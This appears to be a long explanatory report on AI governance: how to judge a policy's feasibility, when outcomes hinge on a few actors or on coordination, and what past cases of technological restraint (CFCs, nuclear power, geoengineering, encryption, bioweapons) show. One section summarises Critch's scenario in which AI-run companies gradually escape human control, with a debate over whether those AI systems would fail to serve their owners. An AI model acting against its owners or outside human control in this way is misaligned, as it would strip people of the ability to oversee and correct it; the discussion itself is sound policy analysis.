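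A *randomised trial* gives the best evidence that a policy caused an outcome. Researchers assign people to two groups by lottery, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the treatment. For example, a platform could label fake videos for half of its users and compare how often each half shared them. The result may not hold for other people, products or years. Governments also cannot randomise every policy. They cannot withhold the weights of frontier models from half the world, because users in the other half could send them copies.

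A trial may also measure only one of the many steps that lead to an outcome. In a laboratory trial that most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters misjudged, researchers measured how much AI helped novices with biological tasks, but not how many people want to start an epidemic or how many of them would succeed.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups. It combines estimates of how many people could make a virus and evade the authorities, how many of them would try, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from about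 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Righetti's 90% ranges for the two probabilities are very wide, at 0.02–1.4% and 0.15–13%. Much of the uncertainty affects both estimates alike, so the overlap between the ranges does not mean that AI might make no difference. If more people want to attack than he assumes, for example, both estimates are too low. The model is mainly useful for showing where a policy would act. Screening DNA orders makes it harder to obtain a virus, while vaccines reduce deaths after an attack.

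Righetti's results look similar to the 2025 survey's, but they provide only limited confirmation because he helped write the survey study, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped him run a survey to review his model.

### What makes a policy feasible

Estimating *q* requires knowing what might stop people from adopting a policy. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as a relation between agents, their actions, an outcome and a historical context. Whether a policy is feasible therefore depends on who would adopt it, where, and by what date.

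They propose two tests. The yes-or-no test asks whether a *hard constraint*, such as a law of nature, rules the outcome out. The test of degree asks how likely an agent is to succeed if it tries, given *soft constraints* such as the economy, institutions and culture. In her own paper, Lawford-Smith writes the second test as

*feasibility of O = P(O given the best available action)*

She imagines a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they spoil. If a fruit-pickers' union is nearby and free, picking them in time is highly feasible. If only one person is available, it is close to impossible, however hard that person works. In practice, calling a lever "feasible" means choosing a cut-off on a scale, because the yes-or-no test is too permissive to be much use in politics. For example, no hard constraint prevents every AI developer in the world from closing its weights next month, but that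 is too unlikely to plan on.

The answer also depends on who is acting. Lawford-Smith observes that it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because he would have to let them leave first. Similarly, Meta could easily label fake videos on Instagram, but a campaign group that wants the labels needs Meta to add them.

Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's own motivation when judging feasibility, so that people who refuse to do something can't excuse themselves by calling it infeasible. She does count other people's motivation, as part of the circumstances in which the agent acts. The philosopher David Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that if we assume agents try, we miss the obstacles that prevent them from trying.

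What *q* should include depends on who will use the estimate. A minister deciding whether to propose a DNA-screening law should include parliament's willingness to pass it, but not her own willingness to propose it. A hospital planner deciding how many beds to prepare should include both. Jewell and Cherp's 2023 paper applies the same principle to climate research, where analysts should treat their audience as free to choose but not as in control of everyone else.

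Feasibility also depends on cost relative to the capacity to bear it. Giving up coal was expensive for Germany because it had a large mining industry and fairly young power stations, but its government still negotiated an exit and promised affected communities more than €40 billion. Similarly, an AI rule that a large company could afford to follow might bankrupt a small one, and a regulator with no technical staff might be unable to enforce it.

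Jewell and Cherp warn against mistaking desire for capacity. But strong motivation sometimes makes up for weak capacity. Pakistan, alarmed by India's bomb programme, built a nuclear power plant when its economy was worth $13 billion, although most countries that built one had economies of more than $50 billion. Such cases are rare, but they show that soft constraints make an outcome less likely, not impossible. The constraints also loosen as costs fall and institutions improve.

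Fairness mainly bears on whether a policy is desirable, but Sevekari, Brown and colleagues argue in *Justice can and should become a part of feasibility assessments* that neglecting it can undermine a policy's eventual success. People who bear an unfair share of the burden may block a law or evade it, so fairness belongs in *q* to the extent that it affects success.

Policies that are feasible separately may not be feasible together. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) calls this a problem of "co-feasibility". A government might have the votes and money for DNA screening or for a new regulator of AI models, but not for both. Adding up the expected effects of each would then overstate what policy can do. In a comparison of climate models summarised by PNNL (2024), a US national laboratory, limits on governments' ability to carry out policies considerably reduced the best available chance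 of holding warming to 1.6°C.

One way to estimate *q* is to list the obstacles to a policy and judge whether its supporters can overcome them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the *inside view*. It tends to produce overconfidence, and extra detail can make a plan seem more likely to succeed than it is. Taking the *outside view* means looking at how often similar past cases succeeded. For DNA screening, one might check how often the major economies all passed comparable safety laws within three years of a proposal.

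The estimate of *q* then depends heavily on the choice of comparison. DNA screening resembles ordinary product regulation, which governments pass routinely. A worldwide end to open frontier models looks more like arms control, where rivals must trust each other or verify compliance. Two reasonable people could therefore put *q* for the whole package at 0.1 and 0.6. On the 2025 medians, the expected risk would be about 1.2% for the first and 0.7% for the second, even though they agree on how well the safeguards work.

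## When does an outcome depend on the choices of a few actors?

To tell an actor-dependent outcome from a coordination-dependent one, it is necessary to know how many actors could change it and whether others would take their place. There are three steps to finding out:

1. List the actors who could cause the outcome or prevent it.
2. Check whether each of them is *pivotal*, meaning that its choice alone would change the outcome, given what the others do.
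3. Estimate how soon, and how fully, someone else would replace an actor that abstained.

Suppose five laboratories each have an AI model that finds security flaws in software as well as a professional does, and we want to know whether anyone will be able to download such a model by the end of 2027. The actors who could affect this include the five laboratories, employees who could leak a model, thieves who could steal one, and governments that could forbid publication. (A real list would add chip makers and cloud companies.) If four of the laboratories will keep their models private whatever happens, and nobody leaks or steals one, the fifth is pivotal because the outcome depends on whether it publishes. If two have already published theirs, none of the other laboratories is pivotal, because the public already has such a model.

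Now suppose the fifth laboratory holds back, but a sixth catches up four months later and publishes. The fifth has only delayed the outcome. The delay is useful because software companies could repair many flaws in four months, but it prevents the outcome as stated only if it lasts past the end of 2027.

A small group can change an outcome even if no single member can. If two laboratories would each publish a model regardless of what the other does, neither can keep it private alone, but they could do so by agreeing not to publish. Anyone using the test should therefore repeat the second step for pairs and small groups before concluding that nobody can change the outcome.

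### Weakest links, best shots and sums

The number of actors who matter depends on how their choices combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways in which people's efforts can combine into a public good, something that benefits everybody whether or not they helped to provide it. If the individual contributions are *x₁* to *x_N*, the amount available to everyone is

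- *min(x₁, …, x_N)* for a weakest link, where one failure is enough to spoil the result
- *max(x₁, …, x_N)* for a best shot, where one success is enough
- *x₁ + … + x_N* for a sum, where all contributions add up.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these structures to relations between countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

Keeping the flaw-finding model private is a weakest-link problem. All five laboratories have to protect it, and one publication or theft undoes the work of the other four. Barrett's clearest example of such a problem is eradicating a disease, which fails if the disease survives in a single country.

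Finding repairs for the flaws is closer to a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds and publishes repairs for a widely used program, nobody else needs to repeat the search. Similarly, American researchers developed the polio vaccines for use in the United States, and countries around the world now use them. A government that wants the repairs needs to persuade or pay only one capable laboratory. Installing the repairs is a different problem, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired computer to get into a network.

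The number of AI-written scam messages that people receive is a sum. Thousands of senders contribute to it, using models from many suppliers. A supplier that blocks scammers lowers the total, but some of them will switch to another model. If they replace a share *s* of the blocked messages, then

*net reduction = direct reduction × (1 − s)*

If a supplier blocks 10 million scam messages and scammers send 60% of them by other means, the total falls by 4 million. Barrett describes the same effect in pollution control as "trade leakage". Countries that cut their pollution raise costs for their own industry, so polluting production moves elsewhere. But an outcome that depends on the total of everyone's contributions rarely requires everyone to contribute. Anomaly (2009), reviewing a later book by Barrett, observes that Monaco emits too little greenhouse gas to matter much to the climate. The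 number of scam messages would depend on a few actors if three suppliers accounted for most of them and scammers had no other way to send them.

The structures also give people different reasons to contribute. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to provide too little of a public good, but that the shortfall is milder for weakest links and worse for best shots. Someone who shirks in a weakest-link problem loses the shared benefit too, while in a best-shot problem everyone can wait for someone else to make the effort. Barrett is more hopeful about best shots when one actor gains more than the whole cost, as the United States did from polio vaccines. He is less hopeful about some weakest links, such as preventing bioterrorist attacks. Each country gets only part of the worldwide benefit of prevention and cannot rely on the others to do their part, so countries tend to spend less on prevention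 and more on limiting the damage. A laboratory that expects a rival's model to leak has a similar reason to neglect its own security.

Small groups also find it easier to enforce agreements. Barrett argues that countries cooperate when they expect severe and credible punishment if they don't. Two countries that share a lake can each promise to clean it only if the other does, and each would actually stop if the other did. With many countries, those that stop cooperating to punish one defector mostly harm themselves. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the members implemented it anyway.

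### How risk grows with the number of actors

When a single act is enough to cause an outcome, the risk depends heavily on how many actors are able to commit it. If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of acting in a given year, the chance that all of them abstain is *(1 − p)^N*. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

The table shows the results when *p* is 1%.

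| Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts | Reduction if one actor is sure to abstain (points) | Chance that at least one acts if *p* falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.96 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.37 | 39% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.007 | 92% |

Stopping one actor reduces the risk by *p(1 − p)^(N−1)*, the chance that this actor is pivotal, meaning that it would have acted and nobody else would. With five actors, stopping one removes about a fifth of the risk. With 500, stopping one barely reduces it, and even a policy that halves everyone's probability leaves a 92% risk. So an outcome can move from actor-dependent to nearly robust because more people gain the ability to cause it, even if nobody becomes more reckless.

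The actors may also pose different risks. Suppose four laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of publishing a dangerous model and a fifth has a 4.6% chance. The average is still 1% and the total risk is still about 5%, but stopping the fifth laboratory would cut the total to 0.4%. A policymaker who looks only at the average could miss the laboratory that poses most of the risk.

The formula also assumes that the laboratories decide independently, which is often unrealistic. Suppose they all rely on the same safety test, which wrongly clears the model one time in ten. When that happens, each laboratory has a 10% chance of publishing the model; otherwise, none publishes it. Each laboratory's overall chance of publishing is still 1%, but the chance that at least one publishes cannot exceed 10%, however many laboratories there are. For 100 laboratories, the formula would give 63%.

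Shared errors have the opposite effect when harm requires every safeguard to fail. Five independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will all fail once in ten billion cases. If they depend on a common test in the way just described, they will all fail once in a million cases, 10,000 times as often. A regulator that adds a fifth safeguard of the same design may therefore gain much less than it expects.

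The laboratories' choices are also not independent if one laboratory can substitute for another. If customers look for another supplier when one laboratory refuses to publish, the others have more reason to publish. Stopping one laboratory then reduces the risk by less than the table suggests.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

One actor's choice can cause harm even when every actor means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want the common good and can each act without the others' consent. Each member estimates the value of acting, and some estimates are too high, so whether the group is affected depends on its most optimistic member. For example, in 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Many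 other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

In the model, the true value of the act is *V\** and each member's estimate is *V\** plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one member wrongly thinks a harmful act is beneficial is

*p = 1 − F(−V\*)*

and the chance that at least one does is again *1 − (1 − p)^N*. Suppose *V\** is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One actor alone would then make the mistake 16% of the time. With four actors the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

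Even if actors cannot communicate, they can correct for this by each asking what the act is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In a version of the model where good and bad acts are equally likely, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an actor should act only if its estimate of the act's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. If actors can communicate, they can share their evidence or hold a majority vote.

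The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, the most pessimistic government decides the outcome, and a good treaty may fail because that government underestimates its value. A unanimity rule that prevents excessive unilateral action can therefore also block worthwhile joint action.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people behave in such situations, using eight main experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. People generally acted too often because they gave too little weight to what others might know. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This is mildly encouraging for decisions that a few leading laboratories control, but the participants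 always shared a goal, while laboratories also compete for customers and investors.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* has drawn two main criticisms. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect all agents, since rational ones would allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree about ideally rational agents but doubt that people can do the calculations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that mavericks have often done good against the wishes of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The case for caution is stronger when an act is irreversible, such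 as publishing a model, because a laboratory that holds the model back can still publish it later.

### Dividing responsibility

If three laboratories publish equivalent models in the same week, none of them is pivotal, yet it would be odd to say that none of them caused the outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure for such cases. The *degree of responsibility* of an actor who is a cause of an outcome is

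*1 / (k + 1)*

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the actor to become pivotal. In an election that ends 6–5, each voter on the winning side is already pivotal, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 election, five others must switch before any one vote becomes critical, so each voter's degree is 1/6. For the three laboratories *k* is 2, because two would have to abstain before the third became pivotal. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the laboratories that did not publish have a degree of 0.

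In simple cases like this one, *k + 1* is also the smallest number of actors, including the one in question, who could have prevented the outcome by choosing differently. It therefore roughly indicates where an outcome lies on the scale from actor-dependent to coordination-dependent. It does not measure how hard it would be for those actors to agree, since three laboratories under one government may agree more easily than two in rival countries.

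Actors can also have unequal weight. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a weighted election in which the largest voter is critical and has a degree of responsibility of 1. A smaller voter has a degree of 1/2 because it would become critical if the largest split its votes evenly. The paper stresses that these degrees do not behave like probabilities. If a laboratory with a degree of 1/3 had abstained while two others published, the outcome would have stayed the same rather than becoming a third less likely.

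An example from Chockler and Halpern illustrates substitution. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the outcome would depend on her throw if Billy did not throw, and Billy's is 0. A laboratory that publishes a week before its rival would have is in Suzy's position. It caused the release, but a policy that stopped only this laboratory would have delayed the release by a week.

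Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which they define as the degree of responsibility an actor should expect to have, given what it knows. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a laboratory about to publish thinks that each of two rivals has an even chance of publishing too, its degree of blame is ¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ⅓, or about 0.58.

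The formula roughly matches how people assign responsibility, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016). But by design it leaves out an actor's intentions and the alternatives they had, so an actor with a low degree of responsibility may still be to blame.

### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

Knowing who the actors are sometimes does little to predict an outcome, because the actors are interchangeable. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares such cases to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives, though different people may lead at different times.

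Critch's main example is a fictional story about companies competing to automate. Software becomes able to do most of a manager's work, and companies that decline to use it make decisions more slowly and lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need human workers or customers. People cannot shut them down without losing things they depend on, and the companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. The story ends the same way when Critch retells it with engineers automated before managers, and again when he includes banks and governments that try to keep up. In that last version, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind.

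Critch attributes this to a control loop, a mechanism that brings a process back on course after a disturbance. Here the loop is competitive pressure, which rewards whichever company automates next. Persuading one company to stop would achieve little, so he recommends reducing the pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate. Changing a whole group's plan can even be easier than persuading one member to abandon it.

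The post's three versions illustrate the idea but are not evidence that events would unfold this way, since the writer chose the endings. One reader objected that the writer assumes too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist automation.

Other researchers made a deeper objection in the published exchange about the stories. They argued that the story requires AI systems that fail to serve even their own owners. If the AI systems that run these companies were aligned with their owners, meaning that they tried to do what the owners want, they would warn the owners of the danger and help them bargain for a way out. Governments would get the same warning. A few major powers could then force their own companies to slow down, since they are few enough to negotiate and rich enough to bear the cost.

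Critch agreed that the disaster would be a failure of bargaining, but he thought it could happen anyway. Each board of directors might reduce its supervision a little to keep up with its rivals, while wishing that all of them would stop. He also pointed out that antitrust law can prevent competitors from making agreements. The bargaining objection is convincing for a sudden and obvious danger, because a few governments would have the motive and power to act. It is weaker for a gradual loss of control, where no single step seems serious enough to start negotiations. Both sides think the outcome depends on coordination, and they disagree mainly about how difficult coordination would be.

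### Structural risk and accountability

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had made a similar point about how people classify AI risks. Analysts usually divided them into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories focus on one person or system whose behaviour could have been different. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a *structural* perspective for risks that would stay about the same even if one actor behaved differently. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats Critch's processes as essentially the same idea.

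One example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. An engineer who left the braking on might have prevented this death, so this crash depended on very few people. The number of such crashes across the industry depends more on the pressures that engineers at every company face. A national regulator can change those pressures for all companies at once, but no comparable authority exists over countries.

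*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the category of "structural risks" has vague boundaries, because most harms have both individual and structural causes. The structural perspective is more useful as a check on the second step of the test. If replacing one actor with another would leave the risk unchanged, policy should target the incentives the actors share.

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Stuart Russell later classified large-scale AI risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. In five of their six types, the technology's creators can be identified. They may have misjudged or ignored its effects, or someone may have used it as a weapon. In the remaining type, *diffusion of responsibility*, no one in particular is primarily responsible. One example is the "flash crash" of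 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

The people who could prevent a harm may not be the ones accountable for it. No single trading company was primarily responsible for the flash crash, but a stock exchange can halt trading for all the companies that use it. Few other AI systems depend on a single marketplace in this way. *TASRA* warns that data protection laws in the European Union and California may affect only where harmful algorithms operate, unless other places adopt similar laws.

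## Which past technologies did policy stop, slow or redirect?

Governments have removed at least one useful technology from most of the world. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which first limited CFC production and later ended almost all of it. The protocol phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, according to the Earth.Org article *Lessons for COP30*.

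The small number of producers explains much of this success. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Their plants were a *chokepoint*, a step in a supply chain that few actors control and others can't easily bypass, so governments could regulate the producers instead of everyone who owned a refrigerator. The big producers could also make the replacement chemicals, and because the ban bound all of them, none would lose sales to a rival by switching first. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

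Some producers still violated the ban. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air downwind. Emissions fell after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted. Few other banned products leave traces that a monitoring station in another country can detect.

### Nuclear power in three countries

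Nuclear power shows how much a single country can decide for itself. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, compares countries that had access to much the same technology but treated it very differently.

In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power. The anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each, and Italy had closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A later government that wanted new reactors put the cost of giving up nuclear power at more than €50 billion, but 94% of voters rejected its plans in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident. The policy ended nuclear generation in Italy, but about 5% of the country's electricity comes from nuclear plants across the border, according to The European's opinion piece *Italy's nuclear return marks a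 victory for reason over fear*. The piece welcomes recent moves to bring reactors back, so the ban may prove temporary even after decades.

Regulation helped slow reactor building in the United States, although the country never decided to stop it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI warning shots* describes how the partial meltdown of a Pennsylvania reactor in March 1979 led the public to demand stricter regulation. But the accident cannot explain most of the decline, because orders for new US reactors had peaked in 1973 and fell to zero in 1979, as Works in Progress' *Liberte egalite radioactivite* recounts. Besides regulation, the causes included slower growth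 in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis and high interest rates, which made any large power station harder to finance.

How much money Americans gave up depends on what nuclear power would have replaced. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. AI Impacts assumes that under better rules nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, so moving a fifth of the supply from coal to nuclear would save

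*0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year*

The direct saving from using nuclear power instead of natural gas would be close to zero. Cleaner air would prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year if nuclear power replaced gas, or 20,000 if it replaced coal, but the utilities that decide whether to build reactors would not profit from the cleaner air.

In France, by contrast, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge programme of nuclear construction in 1974 without public or parliamentary debate. Construction of 37 of the country's 57 operating reactors began in the 1970s, and nuclear plants supply about 70% of its electricity. Gaster (2025) argues in *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* that the United States cannot copy this approach because it relied on a highly centralised state and one national company, EDF. A few French officials could commit the whole country to nuclear power,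 while in the United States many utilities decided separately and protesters could defeat plants one site at a time, as they did at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s.

The effects of these policies also grew over time. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts points out that the cost of building reactors at first fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, as is normal for a new technology. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of plants built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Korzekwa concludes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) that limits on using a technology can also slow its development.

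### Restraint among scientists

Scientists have themselves held back some lines of research, usually while few people worked on them. One is stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of geoengineering that would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In a companion study, AI Impacts puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. In Hirshleifer's terms this is a best-shot problem, because one rich country could pay for it alone, but none has. Governments do not know whether the risks are small and are unlikely to find out soon, because most climate scientists oppose the research and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments.

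In 2021, researchers on SCoPEx, Harvard's solar geoengineering project, planned a test flight in northern Sweden that would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, and several Swedish environmental groups published a letter opposing it. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, thinks public advocacy was probably the main reason for the suspension.

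A norm that depends on a small community can also weaken quickly. After Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published a paper on aerosols in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to Korzekwa. People outside the community may ignore the norm. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* reports. Each flight carried less than ten grams of sulphur, far too little to affect the climate, but Mexico banned such experiments in January 2023. Britain's research agency ARIA has since begun to fund small outdoor tests.

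Nobody has deployed the particles, but it is too early to say that governments have resisted a strong temptation to do so. Korzekwa is not surprised, because the particles would work within months or years and warming is not yet very costly. The norm's clearest effect so far has been on research.

Human challenge trials of covid vaccines offered an immediate benefit, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. In these trials, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which can show quickly whether a vaccine works. Korzekwa estimates that they might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a higher estimate of 100,000 to a million lives lost. Both estimates are rough. Researchers would first have had to find a safe dose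 of the virus, and ordinary trials went unusually fast because so many people were catching covid.

The main obstacle to challenge trials was ethics committees. The United States established them by law in 1974 after a scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa suggests that these committees can block very valuable projects because the public blames a committee that approves a fatal trial but hardly notices one that delays a good vaccine. The committees have not ended challenge trials, since researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

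A short pause and new safety rules in the 1970s changed when and how biologists did genetic engineering, but did not stop it. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that matched its risks. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and could enforce them by withholding grants, on which most of the laboratories depended. It relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as the dangers came to seem smaller than scientists had feared. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

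In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning to produce a child, although the United States has no federal ban and a 2005 UN declaration against human cloning is not binding. Nobody has produced a verified human clone. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but they transferred 79 embryos to get two surviving babies. Anyone who tried this with people would risk many miscarriages, and in many countries prison, to serve few customers. The case is therefore weak evidence that policy can stop technologies that millions of people want to buy.

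Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest added to the probability of each of several such decisions. He defined protest broadly to include letters and other public advocacy.

| Decision | Contribution of protest (points) |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx flights | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment, 2012 | 10–30 |
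| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are guesses by Harrison, who spent only a few hours on each case and has joined protests against AI. The pattern is still plausible. Protest seems to have mattered most when one university could give the protesters what they wanted, and least when many governments had to agree or national defence was at stake.

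### Bans that leaked

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by law. It restricted the recruitment of skilled artisans to work abroad from 1719 to 1824, and banned the export of textile machinery from 1774 to 1843. Neither measure could stop people from carrying knowledge abroad. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States without revealing his trade. By the end of 1790 he was running water-powered spinning machines in Rhode Island, about two decades after Richard Arkwright patented the design in England. The laws may have caused some of this delay, but American mills would also have needed time to find capital and skilled workers.

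Encryption was even harder to contain, because a program costs almost nothing to copy. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export encryption programs only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a network of computers to try them all. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, took three and a half hours to break a 40-bit key using about 250 university computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so he could not have come close to breaking the 128-bit keys that Americans could use inside the country.

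Phil Zimmermann published a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign suppliers, and the government dropped most of the export restrictions on encryption in January 2000.

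Because of the rules, many people abroad spent several years using web browsers that had weak encryption by default, which presumably made them easier to spy on. The government could influence the mass market through a few American software companies, but it could not stop determined people from getting a better program. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that attackers could exploit this.

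The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons. After joining as an original party, it expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. Korzekwa says this programme is the best example he can think of where a government secretly did something that most people consider unethical.

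President Richard Nixon ended the United States' offensive programme in 1969, more than two years before the convention existed, so the US case is not good evidence that the convention restrained countries. It may still have restrained others.

### Did the abandoned technologies pay?

Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that restraint is more common than people think. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and OGAS, a Soviet plan for an early kind of internet. He writes that people remember the weapons states built and the treaties that failed, while unfinished projects get only a brief mention. Maas has described a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more study.

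A list like this can show that restraint happens, but not how often, because researchers built it by looking for cases of restraint. Nobody has a list of every technology that people were tempted to develop. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because historians can roughly count the attempts. *Paths Untaken* reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

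A more serious objection is that people may have dropped some of these technologies simply because they were unprofitable. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found this deeply implausible and proposed a simpler reason, that batteries stored too little energy until recently. Battery chemistry was a real limit for most of the twentieth century, so culture probably made a small difference at most, even if more demand for electric cars would have funded better batteries sooner.

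Maas accepts that cost or apparent impracticality explains some of his cases, but he attributes others to political infighting, treaty commitments or moral concern. These motives are hard to separate, because officials who cancel a project for moral reasons may find it easier to blame the budget.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition. It counts a case only if some actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This excludes projects that merely cost too much, but it can be hard to tell whether any particular actor would have captured the value. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world without making money for any company. Moderna might not have sold many more vaccines by finishing a month earlier, because demand was not changing that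 quickly. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show actors resisting strong temptations.

Many of the examples also concern only one or two countries. If Italy closes its reactors while China builds dozens, Italian policy has changed what happens in Italy but not the future of nuclear power. To show that restraint delayed a technology worldwide, a historian has to check whether other countries kept developing it and how much they learned from one another.

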